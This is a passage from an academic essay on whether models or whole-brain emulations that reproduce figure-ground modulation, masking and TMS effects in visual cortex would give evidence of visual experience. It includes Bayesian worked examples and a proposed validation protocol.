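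The modellers trained the network to produce the enhancement, so that result is not very surprising either. They think this training explains why attention has a larger effect in V1m than in V1, and why the centre of an attended square becomes more active than its edge. They also found surround suppression in V1m, which is more impressive because they did not train the network to produce it.

The model makes only one pass up and one pass down. The returning signals change the feedback units but not the feedforward units that drive the next area, so activity never goes round a loop. Recognising the square helps the network mark its surface, with no effect in the other direction. Papale and colleagues list the lack of full recurrence as a limitation. A system can therefore show delayed FGM through feedback alone, without the kind of recurrent processing that matters to recurrent processing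 theory (RPT).

The paper does not report testing the network with a mask. A mask would probably interfere with the figure signal, because feedback from the figure would arrive when V1m units were already responding to the mask. We can't infer from this the stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) at which the signal would recover.

### A figure signal from inhibition alone

Hans Supèr, who did the lesion experiments with Lamme, later worked with colleagues to build models that have neither feedback nor horizontal connections. *Feed-Forward Segmentation of Figure-Ground and Assignment of Border-Ownership* describes the first, which has three layers of spiking neurons. Each layer contains two grids of 64 by 64 neurons, one for the tilt of the segments in the square and one for the tilt of those in the background. The first layer turns the picture into spikes, the second separates the figure from the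 background, and the third signals which side of a border belongs to the figure.

The separation takes one subtraction. Each neuron in the second layer receives excitation from the neuron directly below it, and inhibition in proportion to the share of first-layer neurons that are active in the same grid. Let r be the fraction of the picture that the figure covers, E the strength of the excitation and I the strength of the inhibition. The neurons that respond to the segments in front of them then receive

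figure: E − I × r

background: E − I × (1 − r)

*Noise destroys feedback enhanced figure-ground segmentation but not feedforward figure-ground segmentation* (Romeo, Arall and Supèr, 2012) sets E to 400 and I to 700. If the figure covers a quarter of the picture, neurons on the figure receive 400 − 175 = 225 and fire, while neurons on the background receive 400 − 525 = −125 and stay silent. The calculation works only if the figure covers less than half of the picture, and in simulations the model fails at about 40%.

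The model finds the region that covers less of the picture. This often works, since people tend to see small regions as figures. But neurons in monkey V1 also respond more strongly to the figure when the two regions are equal in size. The model could not reproduce this. It also has no information about depth, so it could not reproduce the results from Zipser and colleagues' depth display.

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2019), in *Early recurrence enables figure border ownership*, object that the modellers give the network the "answer" in advance by supplying separate maps of the figure and the background. This is partly fair, because the model starts with two complete, clean shapes, while real neurons have to work from scattered line segments. But orientation-selective neurons in V1 would also separate the two tilts, and the model still has to work out which map contains the figure.

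The model's timing is a bigger problem. In the model, the figure signal appears about 5 milliseconds after the stimulus, at the border and the centre at once. In V1 it appears at the border first, and usually begins 30 to 80 milliseconds after a neuron's first response. The modellers reply that real neurons need about 10 milliseconds to work out orientation, a step the model skips, and that some figure signals in visual cortex begin only 10 to 20 milliseconds after the first response.

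This correction brings the model close to the fastest recorded signals, but many of those are border signals. The model still does not explain the late enhancement at the figure's centre, which lesions and anaesthesia abolish. Background neurons in the model's second layer are silent from the start, unlike those in V1, so the layer produces a figure signal but not a late one.

### Masking without feedback to interrupt

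Supèr and Romeo tested a two-layer version of the model with the kinds of mask that Lamme and his colleagues had used in monkeys. The pattern mask was a random arrangement of active and inactive pixels, and the uniform mask activated every pixel. At short SOAs, the pattern mask reduced the second layer's response to the figure from 240 spikes per second to 117, counted over 50 milliseconds, and the response to the background rose to the same level. FGM weakened as the SOA shortened and almost vanished at the shortest, while the first layer's response hardly changed. The uniform mask did not abolish FGM at any SOA.

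The pattern mask works by changing how much inhibition neurons receive. In the grid for the figure's tilt, it activates many more neurons, so the neurons on the figure receive more inhibition. In the grid for the background's tilt, it reduces the inhibition that had kept the background neurons silent.

The uniform mask leaves the background neurons strongly inhibited. Neurons on the figure can still fire despite the mask through rebound, a burst of firing that follows strong inhibition. As a result, figure-ground modulation was strongest when the mask came 5 milliseconds after the figure.

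This weakens the inference from masking to feedback, because a network with no feedback can reproduce much of what the two masks do in monkeys. But there are three important differences:

- In monkeys, the first burst survives in the same V1 neurons that lose the figure signal. In the model, the surviving response is in the first layer, which Romeo and colleagues compare to the retina.
- In monkeys, a pattern mask still abolishes FGM at an SOA of about 50 milliseconds. The model's burst is over by then, so such a late mask would have little left to suppress.
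- In the model, the mask raises the response to the background as well as lowering the response to the figure. Supèr and Romeo note that this remains to be tested in visual cortex.

Supèr and Romeo also reproduced the U-shaped curve of metacontrast masking, with its dip at intermediate delays between target and mask onset. With longer masks, the curve split into two dips. Masking was strongest when the target disappeared just as the mask appeared or disappeared, which supports Macknik and Martinez-Conde's emphasis on responses to the end of a stimulus. However, Supèr and Romeo changed the model for these tests so that the two grids represented the target's appearance and disappearance instead of two tilts, and each second-layer neuron received inhibition from both grids. An emulation would have to produce both kinds of masking without such changes.

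In another test, the mask was a second copy of the target in the same place. The model's responses to the second copy were weakest at a delay of about 30 milliseconds, whereas people have the most difficulty at delays of 50 to 300 milliseconds. Supèr and Romeo suggest that this mismatch arises because the human visual system is more complex and takes longer.

### Adding feedback and noise

Supèr and Romeo (2011), in *Feedback Enhances Feedforward Figure-Ground Segmentation by Changing Firing Mode*, added inhibitory connections from the second layer of their model back to the first. Neurons fired in bursts about nine times a second without these connections and more steadily with them. The connections also made the second layer respond more to the figure and less to the background. The feedback had to arrive after the first spikes but within 100 milliseconds of them. Feedback had the largest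 effect when the input was weak. At 80% of the usual feedforward strength, the model showed strong figure-ground modulation with feedback and none without it.

In Romeo and colleagues' simulations, feedback raised the FGM index from 0.14 to 0.48. Neurons responding to the figure went from firing about 1.3 times as much as those responding to the background to 2.8 times as much. A little random noise in the input removed this gain but left the feedforward signal largely intact. Romeo and colleagues suggest that noise is why the brain sometimes fails to separate a figure from its background.

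But monkeys lose more FGM than the model does. When they miss a square, their average response shows no FGM, whereas noise in the model would leave the feedforward part. The lesions abolished the centre signal in monkeys, but removing the model's feedback only weakens it. The model may fit mice better, since silencing their higher areas only weakened FGM.

### A magnetic pulse in a patch of cortex

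A model does not need figures to reproduce the effect of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). In 2004, Yoichi Miyawaki and Masato Okada modelled TMS-induced suppression with idealised neurons in a steady state. In *Spike suppression in a local cortical circuit induced by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2012), Miyawaki, Shinozaki and Okada replaced these with 1,000 spiking neurons that represent one small patch of early visual cortex. Each neuron prefers a particular orientation. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another most strongly, and all of them inhibit one another.

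A picture provides 40 milliseconds of input. The pulse is a 1-millisecond burst of excitatory current that reaches every neuron at once. The neurons fire together and trigger inhibition throughout the patch, which suppresses the response to the picture.

Miyawaki and colleagues counted the spikes that remained after the pulse. They shifted the model's timing so that its first response came 66 milliseconds after the picture, a typical latency for V1. Pulses delivered about 40 to 110 milliseconds after the picture suppressed the response, most strongly at 70 to 75. Removing the connections between neurons weakened the suppression. In preliminary tests, suppression also occurred in networks with random connections, so it does not seem to require a special circuit.

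This model explains why early pulses impair vision, but in Amassian's experiment the impairment lasted longer, up to about 200 milliseconds. Miyawaki and colleagues could reproduce the late part only by prolonging the neurons' activity. They strengthened the excitation within the patch, added a weak, steady input to represent feedback from other areas, or combined smaller amounts of both. All three versions gave a window of impairment about as wide as in the human data.

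The effect of late pulses therefore cannot show whether the brain uses local loops or feedback. The modellers set the strength of the steady input and nothing in the patch affects it, so it isn't part of a loop. They compare the model's spikes with the percentage of letters that people identified, but the model doesn't read letters. It also couldn't reproduce the errors about surfaces that Wokke and colleagues found.

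### A recurrent network that masks disrupt

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) studied how people recognise objects that are mostly hidden. When only about 10% of an object was visible, people chose the right one of five categories 59% of the time. A mask made partly visible objects much harder to recognise when it appeared up to 100 milliseconds after the object first appeared, but it affected whole objects only at the shortest delays.

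The researchers then took AlexNet, a feedforward network trained to classify photographs, and connected the units in one of its top layers to each other. They set the connections so that the activity for each whole object was a stable state. When the network is shown a partly visible object, the activity in this layer changes step by step, tending towards the stable state of a whole object from the same category. This raised accuracy on partly visible objects to 57%.

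Tang and colleagues simulated masking by feeding the mask into the network's recurrent layer after a chosen number of steps. Accuracy was 58% when the mask came after 256 steps and 37% when it came after 2. They had not adjusted the network to reproduce masking, or even to recognise partly visible objects, so this is better evidence than a match that modellers have built in. But the mask may have impaired recognition partly by mixing its features with the object's, as well as by cutting processing short. The team also points out that it cannot convert the network's steps into milliseconds.

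The network's only loops are in a layer near the top, so its early layers receive no feedback. A mask can therefore disrupt recurrent processing and recognition in a system with no late signal like the one in V1. Ciceri and colleagues showed that a model of just three small areas can produce late activity tied to report.

### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues explain why behaviour cannot reveal whether a system uses recurrent processing. They treat an experiment on consciousness as a function from inputs (pictures, masks and magnetic pulses) to outputs (button presses and spoken reports). Mathematicians have proved that feedforward and recurrent networks can both approximate any such function as closely as one likes. So for any recurrent system that reports seeing a square when there is no mask and denies seeing it when there is one, some feedforward system does the same. RPT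 implies that only the recurrent system is conscious, but no comparison of their behaviour could support this. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like RPT are either false or outside science.

The argument applies only partly to FGM, because FGM is activity inside the system. A feedforward network that gives the same reports need not contain any unit whose response to a segment rises when the segment belongs to a figure. The argument's third premise leaves out measurements of a system's internal workings. But its fourth premise is that scientists cannot assume in advance that a brain signal indicates experience, because they are still trying to discover how the two are related. Researchers took FGM seriously because it agreed with what people reported and with what monkeys did. The argument applies fully to the loss of seeing under a mask or a pulse, because that loss is a change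 in the output.

FGM would not always distinguish a recurrent network from a feedforward one. Tang and colleagues note that a recurrent network can be turned into a feedforward one by making a new layer for each time step. Copying 300 milliseconds of activity in 1-millisecond steps would require 300 copies of the network, each driving the next. If a V1 unit fires more for the figure at 100 milliseconds, so does its counterpart in the hundredth copy. Someone who read the copies in order would find the same FGM as in the original, even though no signal returned to the same unit.

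Intervening in the system would be more informative than recording from it. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that feedforward copies tend to behave differently from the original when someone interferes with them. For example, damaging a unit in a recurrent network affects every later step, but damaging one of its counterparts in the copy removes the unit from only one step. To reproduce the effects of a lasting lesion, the experimenter would have to remove the unit from all 300 layers of the copy.

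An emulation would normally keep the brain's loops in its program, so the feedforward version of the argument does not apply to it directly. But *When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version in which a computer simulation of a person's brain controls a robot. The robot would pass every behavioural test that the person passed, so the argument's defenders conclude that we would have no reason to call only one of them conscious.

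Usher and colleagues reply that this relies too heavily on behaviour. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every response in an enormous table. It behaves like an intelligent person, but functionalists generally deny that it is intelligent, because they care about how a system produces its behaviour. If behaviour were the only evidence, functionalist theories would be as untestable as RPT, since different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Usher and colleagues would also accept neural evidence and people's own experience. This seems right, but it is of limited help with emulations, because they also recommend testing theories on humans rather than on very different systems.

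The version of RPT also matters. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a version that requires the algorithm to be recurrent from one that requires the physical system to be recurrent. An emulation on an ordinary computer could meet the first requirement but not the second, and its FGM would be the same whichever version is correct.

### All the signatures in one model

A supporter of RPT can reply that none of these models does everything that a brain does:

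| Model | Figure signal | Effect of a pattern mask | Effect of a magnetic pulse | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papale and colleagues | Yes, and it grows later | Not reported | Not reported | Right order, but very coarse steps |
| Supèr and Romeo, no feedback | Yes, but from the start | Abolishes the figure signal | Not reported | Much too fast |
| Miyawaki and colleagues | No figures in the model | Not reported | Suppresses firing | Close to human data if activity lasts long enough |
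| Tang and colleagues | Not reported | Impairs recognition | Not reported | Steps have no length in milliseconds |

The modellers also built several of the matches into their models. Papale and colleagues trained their network to enhance figures, and Supèr and colleagues chose weights that silence the background. If an emulation copied a brain's wiring and then showed every signature at the right times, without being adjusted to produce any of them, it would do something that none of these models has done.

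This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the small models already match V1, but a weaker argument that only a conscious system could match it. Each team set out to explain one or two effects, so we should not expect its model to show the rest. Nothing obvious prevents someone from combining modulatory feedback, surround inhibition and a realistic response to magnetic pulses in one network and adjusting the delays. The resulting model would be more complicated than any in the table, but still far simpler than a brain.

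Models built from measurements of real cortex, such as the wiring of V1, would be a more demanding test. A model of mouse V1 without higher areas could show how much FGM arises from local connections alone. If the model produced all of the FGM seen in mice, that would conflict with the finding that silencing higher areas weakens it.

Another kind of model is a digital twin, a network trained to predict the recorded responses of a particular animal's neurons. Modellers could train one only on responses to ordinary images and films, then test it with textured squares and masks. If it reproduced the signatures, that would show they can emerge in a model not built to produce them. But a digital twin can predict a neuron's responses without using the neuron's mechanism, so modellers would still have to switch off parts of the twin and compare the effects with those of doing the same in the animal.

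## How much a match would count as evidence, and how to test for one

Small models that nobody thinks can see show figure-ground modulation (FGM), and one of them loses it when a mask follows the figure. So finding the same signature in an emulation would not prove that the emulation sees the figure. It might still make it more probable that the emulation does, by an amount that depends on how the modellers built the emulation and what else could have produced the match.

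### Fidelity and experience

A match could support two claims. One is that the emulation is faithful, meaning that its activity unfolds like the original brain's and for the same causal reasons. The other is that it has experiences. Emulation researchers usually treat these claims separately. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) list levels of success, from an inventory of the brain's parts to an emulation whose activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. They give "mind emulation", which would have subjective experiences, its own level, but set it aside because it is poorly understood and hard to test. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats faithfulness as a quantity, measured by how well a model's predictions match a biological reference, and leaves consciousness out.

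The late signal in V1 is part of the brain's activity, so a match is direct evidence that the emulation is faithful to the brain. Whether a match is also evidence of experience depends on how likely it would be if the emulation had no experiences.

### Updating on the signature

Let S be the finding that an emulation shows the late figure signal and loses it under the same masks and pulses as the brain. Bayes' theorem gives the effect of S on the probability of experience:

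posterior odds = prior odds × P(S given experience) / P(S given no experience)

A probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. All the probabilities in this section are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose the modellers adjusted an emulation until it showed figure-ground modulation (FGM). It would then show FGM whether or not it had experiences, so the probability of FGM might be 0.95 in either case. The likelihood ratio would be 1, and a prior of 0.20 that the emulation has experiences would stay at 0.20, however close the match.

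Now suppose the modellers copied the brain's wiring without using its responses to figures or masks. The probability of finding the signature might be 0.9 if the emulation has experiences and 0.3 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 3, so finding the signature raises the odds of experience from 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.43.

The 0.3 is the hardest of these numbers to justify because it covers two different situations. An inaccurate emulation might happen to produce the signature, as the small models do. Or the emulation might be accurate, but running the right dynamics on a computer might not be enough for experience. To separate these, imagine 100 equally likely possibilities. The emulation is accurate in 40 of them, and there is an even chance that the right dynamics are enough. An accurate emulation passes the test 90% of the time, since noise can hide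 a real signal, and an inaccurate one passes 10% of the time. For simplicity, assume that inaccurate emulations have no experiences.

| Possibility | Number out of 100 | Signature found | Signature not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and the dynamics are enough for experience | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Faithful, but the dynamics are not enough | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Unfaithful | 60 | 6 | 54 |

These numbers give the same 0.9 (18 out of 20) and 0.3 (24 out of 80) as before. If the emulation passes, 42 possibilities remain. It is faithful in 36 of them, so the probability of fidelity rises from 0.40 to 0.86. It has experiences in 18, so the probability of experience is again 0.43. Better tests could bring the probability of fidelity close to 1, but the probability of experience could not rise above 0.5, because the first two rows would still be equally likely.

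If the emulation fails, it is unfaithful in 54 of the remaining 58 possibilities, or 93%. The probability of experience falls to 0.03, but that figure depends heavily on assuming that unfaithful emulations experience nothing. An inaccurate copy of a brain might still have visual experiences, perhaps through loops among higher areas. Suppose 15 of the 60 unfaithful emulations also had experiences. The probability of experience would then be 0.35 before the test and about 0.27 after a failure. A failure may therefore be only weak evidence that the emulation experiences nothing, even though it is clear evidence that the emulation is inaccurate.

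### Why a full match would make the signature redundant

Suppose researchers knew that an emulation matched the brain in every neuron's activity, under every picture and every disturbance. Finding FGM would then tell them nothing more about whether it had experiences. Anyone who knows all the firing rates can already calculate the FGM index, just as someone who has read every entry in a bank statement can already work out the balance. In symbols, with D for the full match in dynamics:

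P(experience given D and S) = P(experience given D)

Statisticians say that D screens off S from experience. The table shows the same thing. Among faithful emulations, half have experiences when the test finds the signature (18 out of 36) and half have them when it does not (2 out of 4). With the table's simplification about unfaithful emulations, the probability of experience is a product:

P(experience) = P(faithful) × P(the right dynamics are enough)

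The test changes only P(faithful). If simulated dynamics are not enough for experience, as Searle thought, a faithful emulation will show the signature anyway.

Chandaria and colleagues build a Bayesian model on a similar idea. In their model, finer levels of description determine coarser ones, and evidence about fine-grained organisation counts for more than surface evidence. Applied to current language models, it gives probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about which level is critical for consciousness. The same assumptions would matter for an emulation, even if everyone agreed on how accurate it was.

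Sandberg and Bostrom are more hopeful. They write that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that different physical systems can have the same mental states. But researchers can observe success only in activity and behaviour, which someone like Searle also expects from a faithful emulation.

Nobody is close to checking a full match. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no experiment has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Until a full match can be checked, FGM is useful as a spot check. Supporters of recurrent processing theory (RPT) have good reason to choose it over other checks, because it samples the part of the dynamics they consider important.

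### Calibration against report

To replace the invented probabilities with better ones, researchers would have to find out how often the signature occurs with and without experience. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to do this for any test of consciousness. A test's sensitivity is the proportion of conscious cases it detects, and its specificity is the proportion of unconscious cases it correctly rejects. In the unfitted example above, the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity is 0.7.

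In people, the obvious method is to show masked figures, ask what the person saw, and count how often FGM accompanies each answer. The result would apply to people, and Bayne and colleagues point out that a test's specificity depends on the population. For example, some patients who cannot move can imagine playing tennis when asked, and brain recordings show that they are doing so. This is good evidence that the patient is conscious, but command-following in an AI system is much weaker evidence.

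They consider three ways to justify a test in a new population. Researchers can argue that it is a version of a test they already trust, but this does not justify using it outside the population in which they trust it. They can appeal to a theory, but scientists take at least 22 theories of consciousness seriously. Appealing to RPT could also be circular, because RPT would justify treating FGM as a sign of experience, and experiments that treat it that way would then support RPT.

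Bayne and colleagues prefer to start with people and work outwards, as the inventors of thermometers did. The first thermometers had to agree roughly with feelings of hot and cold, but people now trust a thermometer over their own skin. For consciousness, researchers would start with reports from healthy adults and look for several tests that agree with the reports and with one another. They would then apply those tests to nearby populations, such as infants or patients with brain injuries. Each step could lead them to revise their confidence in the tests, even for healthy adults.

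Brown, Paul and Birch (2024), in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accept this approach but want animals included from the start, because many tests work across many species. This would suit FGM, which researchers have already measured in people, monkeys and mice. Brown and colleagues also ask whether clinical tests track experience or only functional states, such as wakefulness, that could occur without it. They propose to keep using such tests and see which ones agree.

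This approach is hard to extend to emulations. Bayne and colleagues leave open how to measure the distance between populations, and the choice of measure matters greatly for an emulated monkey. Its activity would resemble a real monkey's more closely than a human infant's does, but physically the emulation might resemble any other program running on the same computer. Comparing people, monkeys and mice can't show whether the physical difference between an emulation and a brain matters, because all of them have living neurons.

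The emulation's own reports do not help either, because the modellers copied the circuits for speech along with those for vision. An emulated person could therefore say "I see a square" whenever FGM appears, whether or not they experience one. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, includes a similar comment about enthusiasm for emulation. If the original person was enthusiastic about surviving in this way, the respondent wrote, a faithful emulation "would continue to express enthusiasm about it by definition".

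Treating the report as independent confirmation would therefore lead to overconfidence. If the report also had a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds of experience would rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 0.69. This is higher than the 0.5 that perfect knowledge of the emulation's faithfulness gave in the example above, because it counts the same evidence twice. Bayne and colleagues recommend comparing independent tests because they are less likely to share errors, but in an emulation, FGM and reports depend on the same copying process. A disagreement between them would be more informative than agreement. If the emulation described squares when its V1 showed no figure signal, and the original person never did this, the copying must have gone wrong somewhere.

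### Imitated markers

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe a similar problem with language models in an essay carried by YFile (2023). LaMDA, a Google language model, was trained on text full of believable descriptions of feelings, so its own descriptions are poor evidence that it has any feelings. Andrews and Birch call this a form of gaming, though it requires no intention to deceive, because the designers built the system to produce what a human might say. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* says that a system may show the markers of sentience either because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

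Fitting an emulation to recordings of FGM creates the same problem in neural activity. The model shows the marker because its makers trained it to. An automatic fitting procedure can adjust millions of connections without anyone intending to fake anything, so the problem remains even though FGM is harder to fake than a sentence.

An unfitted emulation avoids this problem by copying the brain's mechanism. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write convincingly in that person's style. But it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or say that it had none. The equivalent test in vision is to show the emulation figures and masks that played no part in building it, which can rule out imitation of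 the recordings.

### How emulation projects check their models

There is no standard test of fidelity yet. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says that few published attempts to reconstruct a circuit's function from brain data have been validated. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested two methods in 2008. Modellers could build one very detailed "gold standard" model, then simplify it to see how much detail they can remove before its behaviour changes. They could also invent a brain, simulate its scans, and check whether their methods recover the original network. Carboncopies now does something similar in its Brain Emulation Challenge, which gives researchers data from synthetic brains whose wiring the organisers know. A synthetic visual cortex could show whether reconstruction methods preserve the feedback connections that late FGM seems to depend on.

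*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that a simplified model can reproduce the detailed model it came from and still fail to match brain recordings, because the detailed model also rests on assumptions. An emulation might therefore keep its FGM when modellers simplify it, even though that FGM never matched the brain's.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a large battery of tests, covering spike timing, memory, language and much else. An emulation should perform as the original would, so an emulation of a person with dyslexia should have trouble reading. They include tests from consciousness research, such as measuring how complex a network's response to a stimulus is, but use them to measure fidelity. They assume that an accurate emulation would experience sensations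 and do not try to test this. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient for establishing fidelity.

Passive recordings are a particularly weak basis for fidelity. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, show why with a simple system whose state x tends to settle at one of two values:

dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + noise

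Here u is an input that the experimenter controls, and b is how strongly the system responds to it. The constants a, c and d determine where the two stable values lie and how hard it is to move between them. When u is zero, b disappears from the equation, so two systems that differ only in b will behave identically. But a pulse in u that barely moves one system could push the other into its second state.

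García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical networks on 60 simulated systems, one on undisturbed activity and the other on activity driven by inputs. They then adapted each network to 20 new systems. With only two to five measurements from each new system, the network trained on driven activity better predicted how the system would respond to inputs. With more measurements, this advantage faded, and a simple model with the correct equation did about as well. Real brains would be harder to predict, because the simulation had no measurement noise and the researchers could observe its state directly.

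This matters more for magnetic pulses than for masks. A mask is a picture, so recordings of V1 made with other pictures contain some information about how the neurons will respond to it. García Alanis and colleagues cite a model of mouse visual cortex that predicted responses to kinds of stimulus absent from its training, which is evidence that such recordings can help predict responses to new stimuli. Visual recordings contain no direct information about how neurons respond to an induced electric field, so an emulation could match a brain on every picture and still respond wrongly to a pulse.

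### A test protocol

A test that took these problems into account could have five steps.

1. **Seal the test data.** Mapping a brain's wiring destroys it, so experimenters must first record the original animal's responses to textured squares, with and without masks, pulses and temporary silencing of feedback. They then keep these recordings from the modellers, who fit the emulation to other pictures and other disturbances. The modellers also must not use the sealed recordings to choose among several candidate emulations, since that is another way of fitting.

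2. **Register the predictions.** Before anyone opens the sealed data, the modellers publish the emulation's curves for FGM and task performance at each stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) and pulse delay, along with a criterion for passing. The criterion should reflect how consistent the animal is. If the SOA at which its FGM recovers differs by 6 milliseconds between two halves of the recordings, it would be unreasonable to demand a match within 2. The emulation's curves should also be closer to the original animal's than to those of other animals. Because brains are noisy and possibly chaotic, the comparison should use averages and variability over many trials, not individual spikes.

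3. **Silence feedback.** The modellers switch off the feedback axons that the experimenters silenced in the animal, over the same period. Light usually misses some axons in a real brain, so the modellers should leave a similar share active before trying complete silencing. The late figure signal should weaken by about as much as it did in the animal.

4. **Run control models.** The modellers fit feedforward networks to the same data as the emulation, until they predict responses to ordinary pictures about equally well, and then give them the same tests. They could also test copies of the emulation with scrambled feedback connections.

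5. **Measure latencies in simulated time.** If an emulation runs 100 times slower than a brain, a figure signal with a latency of 100 milliseconds takes 10 seconds to appear on the laboratory clock. The modellers must time the figure, mask, pulse and response by the emulation's clock. They should also repeat the tests with shorter time steps. Linssen and Koene warn that steps that are too long can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony, which could shift the late signal or create a false one.

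Testing the control models would replace one of the invented numbers with a measurement. If 2 out of 20 passed, that would support the 10% pass rate for unfaithful emulations in the table. If 12 out of 20 passed, the rate would be 60%, and a pass would raise the probability of experience only from 0.20 to 0.25. The estimate would be rough, because an unfaithful emulation may go wrong in ways that the control models don't. And no control model can show how likely a faithful emulation is to lack experience.

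Bayne and colleagues advise checking first whether a consciousness test was suitable and properly carried out, and the same checks apply when an emulation fails. A figure signal that is missing even without a mask or pulse would be the clearest sign that the visual cortex was emulated inaccurately, provided that the emulated eyes received the right picture. If the emulation passes every test except those with magnetic pulses, the model of the pulse may be inaccurate.

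After an emulation passes, the modellers could apply Sandberg and Bostrom's gold-standard method and remove biological details one at a time. If they replaced the emulated NMDA receptors with a simpler rule and the signature stayed the same, they could not use the signature to tell whether an emulation represents those receptors. The test would then not help anyone who thinks experience depends on them.

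### What each side would conclude

The three answers to what a match would show lead to different conclusions from the same results:

| View of a match | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| It is evidence of experience | The emulation probably has the recurrent processing that experience requires, so it probably sees the square | The copy of visual cortex is inaccurate. The emulation is less likely to see the square, though loops among higher areas might be enough |
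| It shows how the emulation organises scenes | The visual part works. The next step is to look for ignition, or for monitoring of visual signals | The visual part is inaccurate. The emulation could still have experiences if later stages broadcast or monitor what they receive |
| It shows only matched dynamics | The emulation is more likely to be accurate, with no reason to think that accuracy brings experience | The emulation is inaccurate, which was never the main reason to doubt that it has experiences |

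The table of 100 possibilities can represent these views by changing the chance that the right dynamics are enough. For someone who puts that chance at 0.9, a pass raises the probability of experience from 0.36 to 0.77. For someone who puts it at 0.05, a pass raises it from 0.02 to about 0.04. Both would agree on how much the pass raised the probability that the emulation is faithful. Someone unsure which view is right can take a weighted average of the results, as Shiller and colleagues do for AI systems. They assess the evidence separately under 13 views of consciousness and weight each view by how plausible experts find it. They urge caution about the final probabilities.

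An accurate whole-brain emulation would reproduce ignition as well as FGM, so workspace theorists and supporters of RPT might update by similar amounts.

Supporters of RPT and workspace theorists would disagree much more about an emulation of visual cortex alone. If it passed every test, a supporter of RPT could conclude that it probably sees the square, as long as it also meets whatever background conditions the theory requires. A workspace theorist would conclude that it does not, because it has no workspace. The emulation could not say what it saw, because it would have no speech or movement.
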